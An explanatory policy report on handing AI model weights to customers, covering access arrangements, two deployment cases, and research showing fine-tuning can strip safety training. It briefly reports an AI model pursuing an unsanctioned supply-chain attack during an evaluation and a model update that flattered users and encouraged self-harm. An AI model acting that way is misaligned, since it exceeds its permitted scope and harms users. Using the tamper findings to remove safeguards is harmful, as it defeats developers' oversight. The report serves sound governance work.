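# Delivering AI model weights, documentation and training data to a customer: safety, security and contract terms

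## What is handed over when a model is delivered?

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using patterns learned from large amounts of data. The developer, the company that trains and supplies the model, usually keeps it on its own servers or a cloud company's. Customers send requests over a network and get answers back. Most people and businesses use AI this way, which is called hosted access.

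Some customers ask for full model access, which means having the model files on machines they control, in a form they can run, inspect, copy and change. A customer who gets this normally also becomes the operator, the party that runs the model day to day and is responsible for its configuration, monitoring and updates.

"The model" is a loose name for several separate things. OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of a 2025 primer for policymakers, sorts them into code, documentation and data, each of which a developer can share or withhold separately. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the open-source industry group LF AI & Data, gives a more exact list of 17 components, arranged in three classes of increasing completeness. The list was written for public releases, but it works just as well as a checklist for a private delivery.

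### The files

The main item delivered is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. Everything else in the package exists to make the weights usable or understandable. A large language model has billions of weights, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

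The weights are also easy to carry. The file's size in bytes is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the number of weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Engineers can round the numbers to 4 bits, a step called quantization, which loses some accuracy but shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes. Either version fits on a portable drive. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the larger file takes about 19 minutes to send and the smaller one under five. Even a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits fits on one drive, at about two terabytes.

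Running the model is harder than moving it, because the machine has to hold the weights in fast memory along with the working data for every request. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that not everyone who is allowed to download a large model has the practical means to use it. The barrier is equipment, though, which a customer large enough to negotiate a private delivery can usually buy or rent.

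A developer may deliver checkpoints and the optimiser state along with the final weights. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training, and the optimiser state is the data that lets training resume where it stopped. A customer who only wants to run the model needs neither. LF AI & Data ask for the final optimiser state, where there is one, in every class, but require intermediate checkpoints only in the most complete class.

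The weights are a long list of numbers, and a computer can't run the model without also having its architecture, which defines how many layers the network has, how they connect, and what each one calculates. Developers express the architecture partly as code and partly in small configuration files. The package also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes and must match the weights exactly. These files are tiny compared with the weights, but the delivery may be useless without them.

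A delivery can also include inference code, which loads the weights, prepares each input and turns the results into readable output. Published checklists differ on whether it belongs in the minimum package. In a 2026 statement on what "open" should mean for AI, G7 digital and technology ministers include deployment code in even their least open category. LF AI & Data requires inference code only from its middle class upward. Leaving it out hardly matters for a model with a common architecture, because free software will run it. If the design is unusual, a customer without the developer's code has to rebuild it and may end up with a slower or subtly different model. Two separate items are training code, which lets the customer repeat or extend the developer's training, and evaluation code, which lets the customer rerun the developer's tests.

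Documentation explains the other items delivered. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues), a set of template clauses for corporate buyers, defines it to include technical documents, model cards, system cards, interface specifications and configuration guides. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how it scored on tests and where it fails; a system card does the same for the model together with the software around it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the cards attached to downloadable models focus on performance and neglect safety, so a promise to deliver a model "with documentation" is weak unless the parties list the documents.

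Training data is the item developers most often leave out. Even developers who publish their weights typically withhold both the data and any detailed account of it, according to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*. The standard definition in Bridge and colleagues' toolkit for customers assumes that the customer has "no visibility into or control over its composition" beyond what the developer expressly discloses. A customer who wants the data should specify which data. LF AI & Data count the text used for the main training, the examples used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights), the material used to shape the model's behaviour, and the validation and testing sets. Short of handing over the full data, a developer can supply links to public sources plus the code that cleaned them, or the kind of description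 the G7 ministers ask for when data cannot be shared, covering where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Bengio and colleagues distinguish protections "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that work while the model is in use. Model-level safeguards are the first kind. The developer creates them by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse certain requests. They are delivered with the weights, although a customer who can retrain the model can also weaken them. System-level safeguards operate around the model and include input and output filters, abuse monitoring, identity checks and account bans. These are part of the hosted product but not the weights file, and they are rarely listed among the items to be delivered.

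Two of Anthropic's products show the difference between a model's weights and the product built on them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, both with the same underlying model. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, about biology and chemistry, or about distillation (training another model on this one's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model answers instead. Mythos 5 runs with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November update also uses one model with two sets of safeguards and two sets of permitted users. A customer who received those weights would not have Fable in any useful sense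 without the classifiers and the software that acts on them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two downloadable models, warns that some businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems that use the models.

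None of the MOF's 17 components covers filters, abuse monitoring or user checks. That is reasonable in a standard about openness, but a customer who copies the list into a contract will leave these safeguards out. Some safeguards would be hard for even a willing developer to hand over. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. A customer can keep its own logs, but it cannot see attacks on other customers.

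### From hosted access to public release

Solaiman's 2023 paper described model release as a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. Bengio and colleagues now set out seven levels, from models nobody outside the company can access to models whose weights, data and code anyone may take without restriction. These scales measure openness to the public. The table in the *International AI Safety Report* goes straight from fine-tuning through the developer's interface to weights anyone can download, with no row for private delivery to one customer, the subject of this report. Adding private delivery gives seven practical arrangements.

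With hosted access, the customer receives the model's answers and, at most, some connecting software. Bridge and colleagues argue that such a customer buys a right to use a service and does not need a licence to the model, because the customer never copies or runs the model. They caution that using an API sometimes involves downloading a small component to the customer's machines, and that the customer does need a licence for that component.

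With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a variant of the model on them and keeps it on its own systems. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that this is easier for beginners, since the developer supplies the computers and training code, and that it lets the developer inspect and filter the data. However, the developer may retire the base model once a newer one is out.

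In a dedicated cloud instance, the model runs on cloud machines reserved for one customer, often inside that customer's private network. The customer still uses the model through an interface and cannot access the weights. In a sealed on-site deployment, the machines are in the customer's building, but the weights on them are encrypted or otherwise locked.

In the strict sense, a model is delivered when the customer gets full access to it under licence, meaning readable files and permission to use them within limits. Bridge and colleagues' draft licence lets the customer install and run the model on designated systems, for internal business purposes, for the length of the agreement, but does not transfer ownership. That requires an assignment, which developers seldom agree to outside custom projects that the customer pays for.

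Public release is at the far end of the range, and it has several levels. The G7 ministers reserve "Weights Available" for models whose licence restricts use, for example by purpose or country, and "Open Weights" for models under a true open-source licence. They use "Open Source AI" only for releases that also include the training code and either the data or a full description of it.

People discussing these arrangements tend to conflate four separate facts: where the model runs, who can read its weights, who can change or stop it, and who owns it.

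| Arrangement | Where it runs | Who can read the weights | Who can change or stop it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer's or cloud company's servers | Developer, sometimes the cloud company | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning service | Developer's or cloud company's servers | Developer, sometimes the cloud company | Developer; customer chooses the training examples | Developer owns the base model; the contract settles the variant |
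| Dedicated cloud instance | Cloud machines reserved for the customer | Developer, sometimes the cloud company | Customer can switch its instance off; developer can update or withdraw the model | Developer |
| Sealed on-site deployment | Customer's building | Developer only, if the seal holds | Customer can switch it off; only the developer can change the weights | Developer |
| Full model access under licence | Customer's machines | Customer and developer | Customer; developer only by enforcing the contract | Developer |
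| Assignment of ownership | Wherever the customer chooses | Customer, and the developer if it keeps a copy | Customer | Customer |
| Public release | Anywhere | Anyone | Each holder, for its own copy | Usually the developer, which licenses everyone else |

"On-premises" is probably the most misleading term in this area, because it describes where a machine is without specifying whether the customer can read what is on it. Bridge and colleagues use the term for a delivery in which the customer possesses a copy of the model, so their clause is wrong for a sealed machine the customer cannot read. Their definition of "AI Model" can also mislead. It includes the weights but applies however the customer reaches the model, so a contract can grant rights in "the AI Model" without obliging anyone to send a file.

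Under an ordinary licence, the customer controls what its copy of the model does from day to day, even though the developer owns every copy.

### Why a copy cannot be recalled

Under hosted access, each request passes through machines controlled by the developer or a cloud company acting for it, so the developer can stop the service by no longer answering requests. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then later restored both models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists other things a hosting developer can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd behaviour, investigate abuse, update safeguards and retire the model. The developer can do all of this because users reach the weights only through the hosting machines.

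Once someone else has a readable copy of the model on their computer, the developer no longer controls access to it. The files run without contacting anyone, even on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the developer. Copying them leaves the original unchanged and does not alert the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore draws its boundary at the download, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down, and people can copy, modify and pass on the model out of its sight. A developer that later finds a flaw can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

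Most of this literature concerns public release, where the holders are unknown and numerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that websites hosting models can take them down, which deters casual users but does not affect copies already saved elsewhere. Private delivery is better for the developer in one respect, because it starts with a single, known holder. The developer can ask that customer to delete the files and can sue if the customer refuses. But it cannot confirm from outside that the customer has deleted them, or that no copy of the weights remains in a backup, on a contractor's laptop or in a fine-tuned variant.

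## Why do customers want the weights, and who has received them?

Customers have six main reasons for wanting a model's weights: the need to keep their own data secret, networks with no outside connection, rules on where their data may go, fear of losing the supplier, a wish to change the model, and expected savings at high volume. Most of these are reasons to control the machine that the model runs on. The wish to change the model most clearly requires readable files, and the fear of losing the supplier sometimes does too.

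### What each reason requires

With hosted access, the customer sends every prompt to a machine that someone else runs, and a prompt may contain a patient's records or an unreleased design. A contract can forbid the host to keep or study prompts, but the customer largely has to trust the host to comply. A dedicated cloud instance reduces the exposure. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes how Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff could then ask it sensitive but unclassified questions.

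Confidential computing goes further by using hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted or isolated from the machine's owner while they are in use. Apple relies on it to run a model on Google's machines without letting Google read Apple users' requests. A sealed on-site deployment also protects prompts, because they never leave the building. The customer can't fully inspect a sealed machine, so the customer should control its network connection. If it does, the need to keep prompts secret is a weak argument on its own for giving the customer readable weights.

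A customer with an air-gapped network can't use ordinary hosting, because no request can leave the network. The model has to run inside it, but the customer doesn't need to be able to read the weights. A sealed machine is enough if it can start and keep running without contacting the developer, and if someone can carry in updates and spare parts. Google sells Gemini in roughly this form through Google Distributed Cloud.

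Some laws, contracts and internal policies require data to stay in one country or on approved premises. If the rule is only about geography, a hosted service with a data centre in the right place is enough. A customer who worries about a foreign government's legal reach is harder to satisfy. US authorities can order an American provider to produce data it holds abroad, so an American company's servers in Frankfurt may not reassure a European ministry. Running the model on the ministry's own premises keeps the data away from the provider, whether or not the weights are sealed.

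Continuity is a better argument for having the files. A hosted model can become unavailable because the developer fails, retires it or suspends it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many businesses could manage with a long notice period and a second supplier, although a replacement model will behave differently and a bank or hospital may have to repeat its checks. A sealed machine would keep working through a network outage, but if it needs a renewed licence or a fresh decryption key, it would stop once nobody was left to issue one.

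Escrow is a possible compromise, in which a neutral third party holds the files and releases them only on agreed events, such as the developer's insolvency. The customer then has to run a model it has never operated, probably at short notice. Full model access avoids that problem, but the customer keeps only the version delivered, which will fall behind newer ones.

Customers have the strongest case for readable weights when they want to modify the model. A hosted fine-tuning service can handle modest changes, such as teaching the model a house style, and a sealed machine could in principle offer the same service on site. Neither normally lets the customer choose the training method, merge the model with another, shrink it to run on smaller hardware or study its internals. A laboratory with secret data can't upload that data to an outside fine-tuning service.

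Cost depends on volume. Developers usually charge for hosted models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, so the bill rises with use. A customer that runs its own copy pays a large fixed sum for machines, staff and the licence, and then relatively little for each extra request. It breaks even at this volume:

break-even tokens per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (hosted price per token − own running cost per token)

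As an invented example, suppose the fixed cost is $60,000 a month, the hosted price is $3 per million tokens and the customer's running cost is 50 cents per million. The customer would break even at 24 billion tokens a month, or more than 9,000 a second around the clock. An organisation that works eight hours a day would have to process the same total in a third of the time, so it would need about three times as many machines. That would raise both the fixed cost and the break-even volume.

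These savings come from keeping inexpensive machines busy, so a sealed deployment can provide many of the same savings if the developer prices the licence suitably. Readable weights have a further benefit when the customer wants to compress the model to fit less expensive equipment.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. On 30 January 2025 it announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest o-series models on its newest supercomputer, Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). These models work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories.

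OpenAI published its own account the same day, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). It said it would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model". For nuclear security work, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI can't monitor from its own offices the requests made on a closed network, so people with clearances would have to do some of the work that monitoring software does for a hosted product.

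Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a later model in the o-series. The journalist who wrote it visited the laboratory in January 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned briefcases or guards in its announcements, but carrying the files by hand is plausible because even very large models fit on a few drives and the laboratory keeps its computers off the internet.

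Researchers first used Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a wide range of science. Vox dates its move to the secure network to August 2025. On 28 August the laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". The move cut off several unclassified research projects, which is a large part of the reason for two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) sets out the plans for both, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build using Nvidia's computing platform.

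The laboratory says it uses Venado to study subjects including the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so its scientists depend on records from more than 1,000 earlier tests and on computer simulations of how weapons behave under stress. Staff reach the OpenAI model from their desktop computers and use it much like an ordinary chatbot. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find explosives that are less likely to go off by accident, or weapon parts that are cheaper and safer to make. He was describing hopes for AI tools in general, not results from o3.

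Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." That dependence makes uninterrupted access more important, and a local copy at least protects staff from an outage at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) confirms the deployment again, describing "advanced reasoning models" on Venado as a shared resource for the three laboratories. Neither side's announcements explain who can read the weights. Laboratory administrators may be able to open and copy the files, or OpenAI may have encrypted them and kept the keys, or allowed only its own cleared staff to handle them. The announcements also don't specify Microsoft's role, whether the laboratory may fine-tune the model, or what must happen to the files when the agreement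 ends.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained o3 on secret data. Vox describes the old test records as training data for AI but doesn't say that the AI is o3. In an August fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory proposes using its weapons-test data "to build frontier-class AI models", which it says sustained investment would make possible. If the laboratory intends to train OpenAI's weights on this data, it has a good reason to want full model access. The use it has described so far is scientists querying a model on a closed network, which requires a copy on site but not the ability to read the weights.

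OpenAI has its own reasons to take part. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the national laboratories are valuable partners because they hold decades of scientific data and can generate more through simulation, just as developers are running short of good training data. The paper makes this argument about such partnerships in general, and OpenAI and Los Alamos have not announced that any classified data will go back to OpenAI.

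### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple is a different sort of customer, with hundreds of millions of users and its own AI researchers. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models, the family behind Siri and Apple's other AI features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The features would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see users' requests.

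The companies did not disclose the price or the model's size. An earlier Bloomberg report, collected with other coverage in Tsai's *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute*, put the price at about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple would run the model on its own servers, which would keep its data away from Google.

In March 2026 The Information reported that the agreement gave Apple "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and let it use Gemini to make smaller models for particular tasks or for its devices, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. This technique is called distillation. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, Gemini produces answers along with its written reasoning, and a smaller model learns from both. The blogger John Gruber (2026) was unsurprised.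 He already considered Apple's right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres the clearest sign of an unusually deep deal.

"Complete access" is a journalist's phrase, and the contract's wording is not public. The phrase could mean that Apple's engineers can open and alter the weights, or that they can run the model as much as they like on machines that prevent them from opening the files. Either arrangement is compatible with distillation.

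Apple then "struggled" to get the full Gemini model, which had "trillions of parameters", working on Private Cloud Compute, according to a further report by The Information, quoted in late May in 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Nvidia chips*. Apple built that system on its own chips, from the same line it uses in Macs. Even the smaller model in Bloomberg's report would take up about 600 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, plus working memory for each request. According to the May report, Apple would send some Siri requests to a licensed version of Gemini in Google Cloud and protect them with Nvidia's confidential computing. MacRumors (2026) pointed out that this departed from Apple's original promise to handle every cloud request on its own servers.

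Apple gave its own account in June 2026, when it introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Two more run on servers with Apple's chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud.

MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* reports more details from an Apple press talk. Amar Subramanya, a vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained the first four models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". He also said Cloud Pro was similar in quality to Google's best models. Craig Federighi, who heads software, said Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers.

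These statements support the reports about distillation but neither confirm nor rule out that Apple holds Gemini's weights. A company can collect a model's outputs through a hosted interface, so Apple mainly needed Google's permission and a large number of outputs for this work. Federighi's remark does not rule out a version of Gemini that Google made only for Apple. The origin of Cloud Pro is also unclear, because Subramanya's comment about Gemini outputs covered only the other four models. Apple says all its models "shared a common initial foundation" but does not identify that foundation.

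The case also weakens the usual argument that customers need the weights to keep their data secret. Apple had made privacy a selling point and reportedly had complete access to Gemini in its own buildings, yet it chose to run its most demanding model on Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company protects requests there. Nvidia and Intel hardware isolates the data during processing, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. An Apple device will send a request only to software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period, so the June description was partly a plan.

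### Routine private deployment and Microsoft's rights

Most customers have less bargaining power than Apple or a nuclear weapons laboratory, but some developers sell private deployment as a standard product. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada license models for businesses to run in their own cloud accounts or data centres. Both also publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, so a business that pays for one of those models may be paying for commercial rights and technical support.

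Like "on-premises", the phrase "private deployment" is ambiguous. It can mean a licensed copy on the customer's own servers or a product like Amazon's AI Factories, in which Amazon manages equipment in the customer's data centre. The difference also matters to the seller, because a customer's employees can leak a model they have access to. In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model.

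A customer that mainly wants to modify a model should first test the ones it can download without negotiation, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. If one is good enough, the customer gets readable weights immediately, and the developer of a more capable model doesn't have to hand over its files.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has much broader rights than an ordinary customer. It offers OpenAI's models to its own customers through Azure. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032. Subject to safety guardrails, those rights also cover models that OpenAI builds after reaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical level at which AI matches people across most work.

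Under the same terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. Model weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code are excluded from that category, and Microsoft's rights to them last longer. A business that uses OpenAI's models through Azure has only hosted access, but Microsoft, as the host, has rights to the weights.

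## What can a customer with the weights do that a customer with hosted access cannot?

When a customer receives the weights, the customer, rather than the host, can see what people ask the model and intervene. The developer's system-level safeguards are not delivered with the weights, and the customer can change the model-level safeguards by modifying the weights. How much this raises the risk of misuse depends on who the customer is and what the same people could already do without the delivery.

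### Powers lost and powers gained

| Power | Hosted access | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Developer can examine requests and compare accounts | Customer can keep logs; developer sees only what the customer shares |
| Limiting the rate of use | Developer sets a cap | Customer's hardware sets the cap |
| Banning a user | Developer closes the account | Customer decides who may use its copy |
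| Updating filters | Developer changes them for everyone at once | Customer can install, ignore or remove them |
| Withdrawing a version | Developer stops serving it | Customer can keep running it |
| Fine-tuning | Only through the developer's service, if there is one | Customer chooses the data and method |
| Inspecting the model's internals | Customer normally sees only outputs | Customer can examine every weight and intermediate calculation |
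| Passing on a copy | Customer has no copy to pass on | Customer can do it easily, whatever the licence says |

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not take back and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

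Someone with the weights can also search for the model's weaknesses in private, making as many attempts as the hardware allows. This is harder with a hosted model, because the developer can see each attempt and may ban the account. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers may also use downloadable weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Delivering one customer a model similar to the developer's hosted product may therefore make the hosted product easier to attack.

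A model can cause harm even without a malicious user. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software or suppliers that others rely on) during one of the institute's own cyber evaluations. If a delivered copy behaved this way, the customer would have to notice and stop it.

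### How long safeguards in the weights last

Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests changes its responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can make that knowledge usable again. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model with less than $200 of computing.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models and defences resist tampering better. They subjected 21 downloadable models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which already had special defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they searched 40 settings for the most damaging one. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. A result counted only if the model kept at least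 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is not much of a threat.

Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93, so larger models were no safer in this range. The scores measure answers to test questions, not real-world harm, and the models are far smaller than the leading ones. Still, the results give a developer no reason to rely on refusals once a determined customer can change the weights.

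Hossain and colleagues also applied seven tamper-resistant training methods to three models with 8 billion parameters. On two models, four methods left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two other methods badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their general knowledge scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, yet the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, and one of them, with careful tuning, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a customer who makes a half-hearted attempt at tampering.

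*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Training uses gradients, which are calculations of how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. "Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but they suppress its current answers and leave the gradients intact, so the model can still learn the forbidden material quickly. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model and facts about invented authors, one unlearning method lowered the model's score on the forbidden facts to 0.032, but the score rose to 0.257 after fine-tuning.

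In their alternative, the developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and records which internal units change most. The developer then trains the real model so that those units pass on almost no gradient when it processes such material. This method resisted relearning better than older unlearning methods on two benchmarks and several model families.

That result needs testing by people who did not design the method. Inventors of earlier defences often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small update to the weights. Outside testers found that the best of them withstood only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite.

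### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to stop the model learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list, and in one version of the filter a second AI model reviewed some of them. The stricter version removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

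The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Models whose developers had added protection after the main training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

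Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Restoring the lost medical ability took up to 13 times as much fine-tuning data as it did in a model that had been through unlearning.

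These ratios are encouraging, but the cost in dollars is still small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, leaving viral proteins out of the data for some. Filtering weakened the larger models' predictions about viral proteins and barely affected their predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of rented chip time. They estimate that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset already exists.

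That condition is the main reason filtering still has some value. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology material from a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to create. They suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material may be even harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects most against a customer who has neither the missing data nor experts who could write it.

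Filtering training data has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a document. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination of defences they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely connected skills, such as attacking and defending computer networks. Developers therefore can't yet count on filtering to remove hacking ability from a model that is otherwise good at programming.

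### The same weights with different safeguards

A customer with the weights can run a model without the protections that are outside them. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. If Anthropic delivered the weights to a Fable customer, that customer could run the model without Fable's classifiers and use the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted Mythos customers.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, describes tests of some of the strongest models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The testers checked whether each model could find and carry out an attack by itself on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's security design had passed a review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

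GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

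The simulated network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders would probably be harder to break into. The institute also stresses that the results, which come from tests without safeguards, don't describe the models as the public uses them. These tests are still more relevant to a decision about delivering weights than tests with safeguards, because the customer can run the model without the developer's filters from the first day.

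OpenAI said before Astra's launch that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It responded by expanding its testing of safeguards and security controls. Such tests can support a decision to offer the hosted product, but they provide little evidence about a copy that runs without those safeguards. Before delivering weights, a developer should test what the model could do after a customer modifies it. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI ran a similar test on its gpt-oss models, fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds.

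### The added risk with three customers

Most of this evidence is about models that anyone can download, including people who intend harm. A developer that delivers privately can choose a customer with a good reason to behave. What matters is the added risk, meaning the harm the delivery makes possible beyond what the same people could do anyway. In rough form:

added risk = the sum, over everyone who could use the copy, of (chance that the person attempts serious harm × extra chance of success with the copy × harm done)

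"Extra" means beyond what hosted access, downloadable models and the person's own knowledge already provide. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which facts about a customer matter.

A hospital might want to run a model on patient records inside its own building. Few people would be able to open the model files, and the hospital has no use for help with hacking. Still, a malicious employee could misuse the model, outsiders could steal it, or ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally weaken its safeguards. Each may be unlikely, but with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra the possible harm would be severe, and the hospital would be taking that risk for abilities it doesn't need.

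A less capable model may be good enough for the hospital. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372, and the test cost $20.68 to run. GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, scored 0.325, and its test cost $3.73. The difference in scores could matter to patients, so the hospital would have to run its own comparison. If the downloadable model performs well enough, the hospital can use it without giving potential attackers anything they could not already get.

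If the hospital needs a stronger model, the developer could try to deliver one without the dangerous skills. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates a skill in a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove. The hospital would receive the reduced version, and a more trusted customer would receive the full one. The developer would need to choose carefully what to remove, because a hospital that treats infectious diseases needs a model that knows about viruses.

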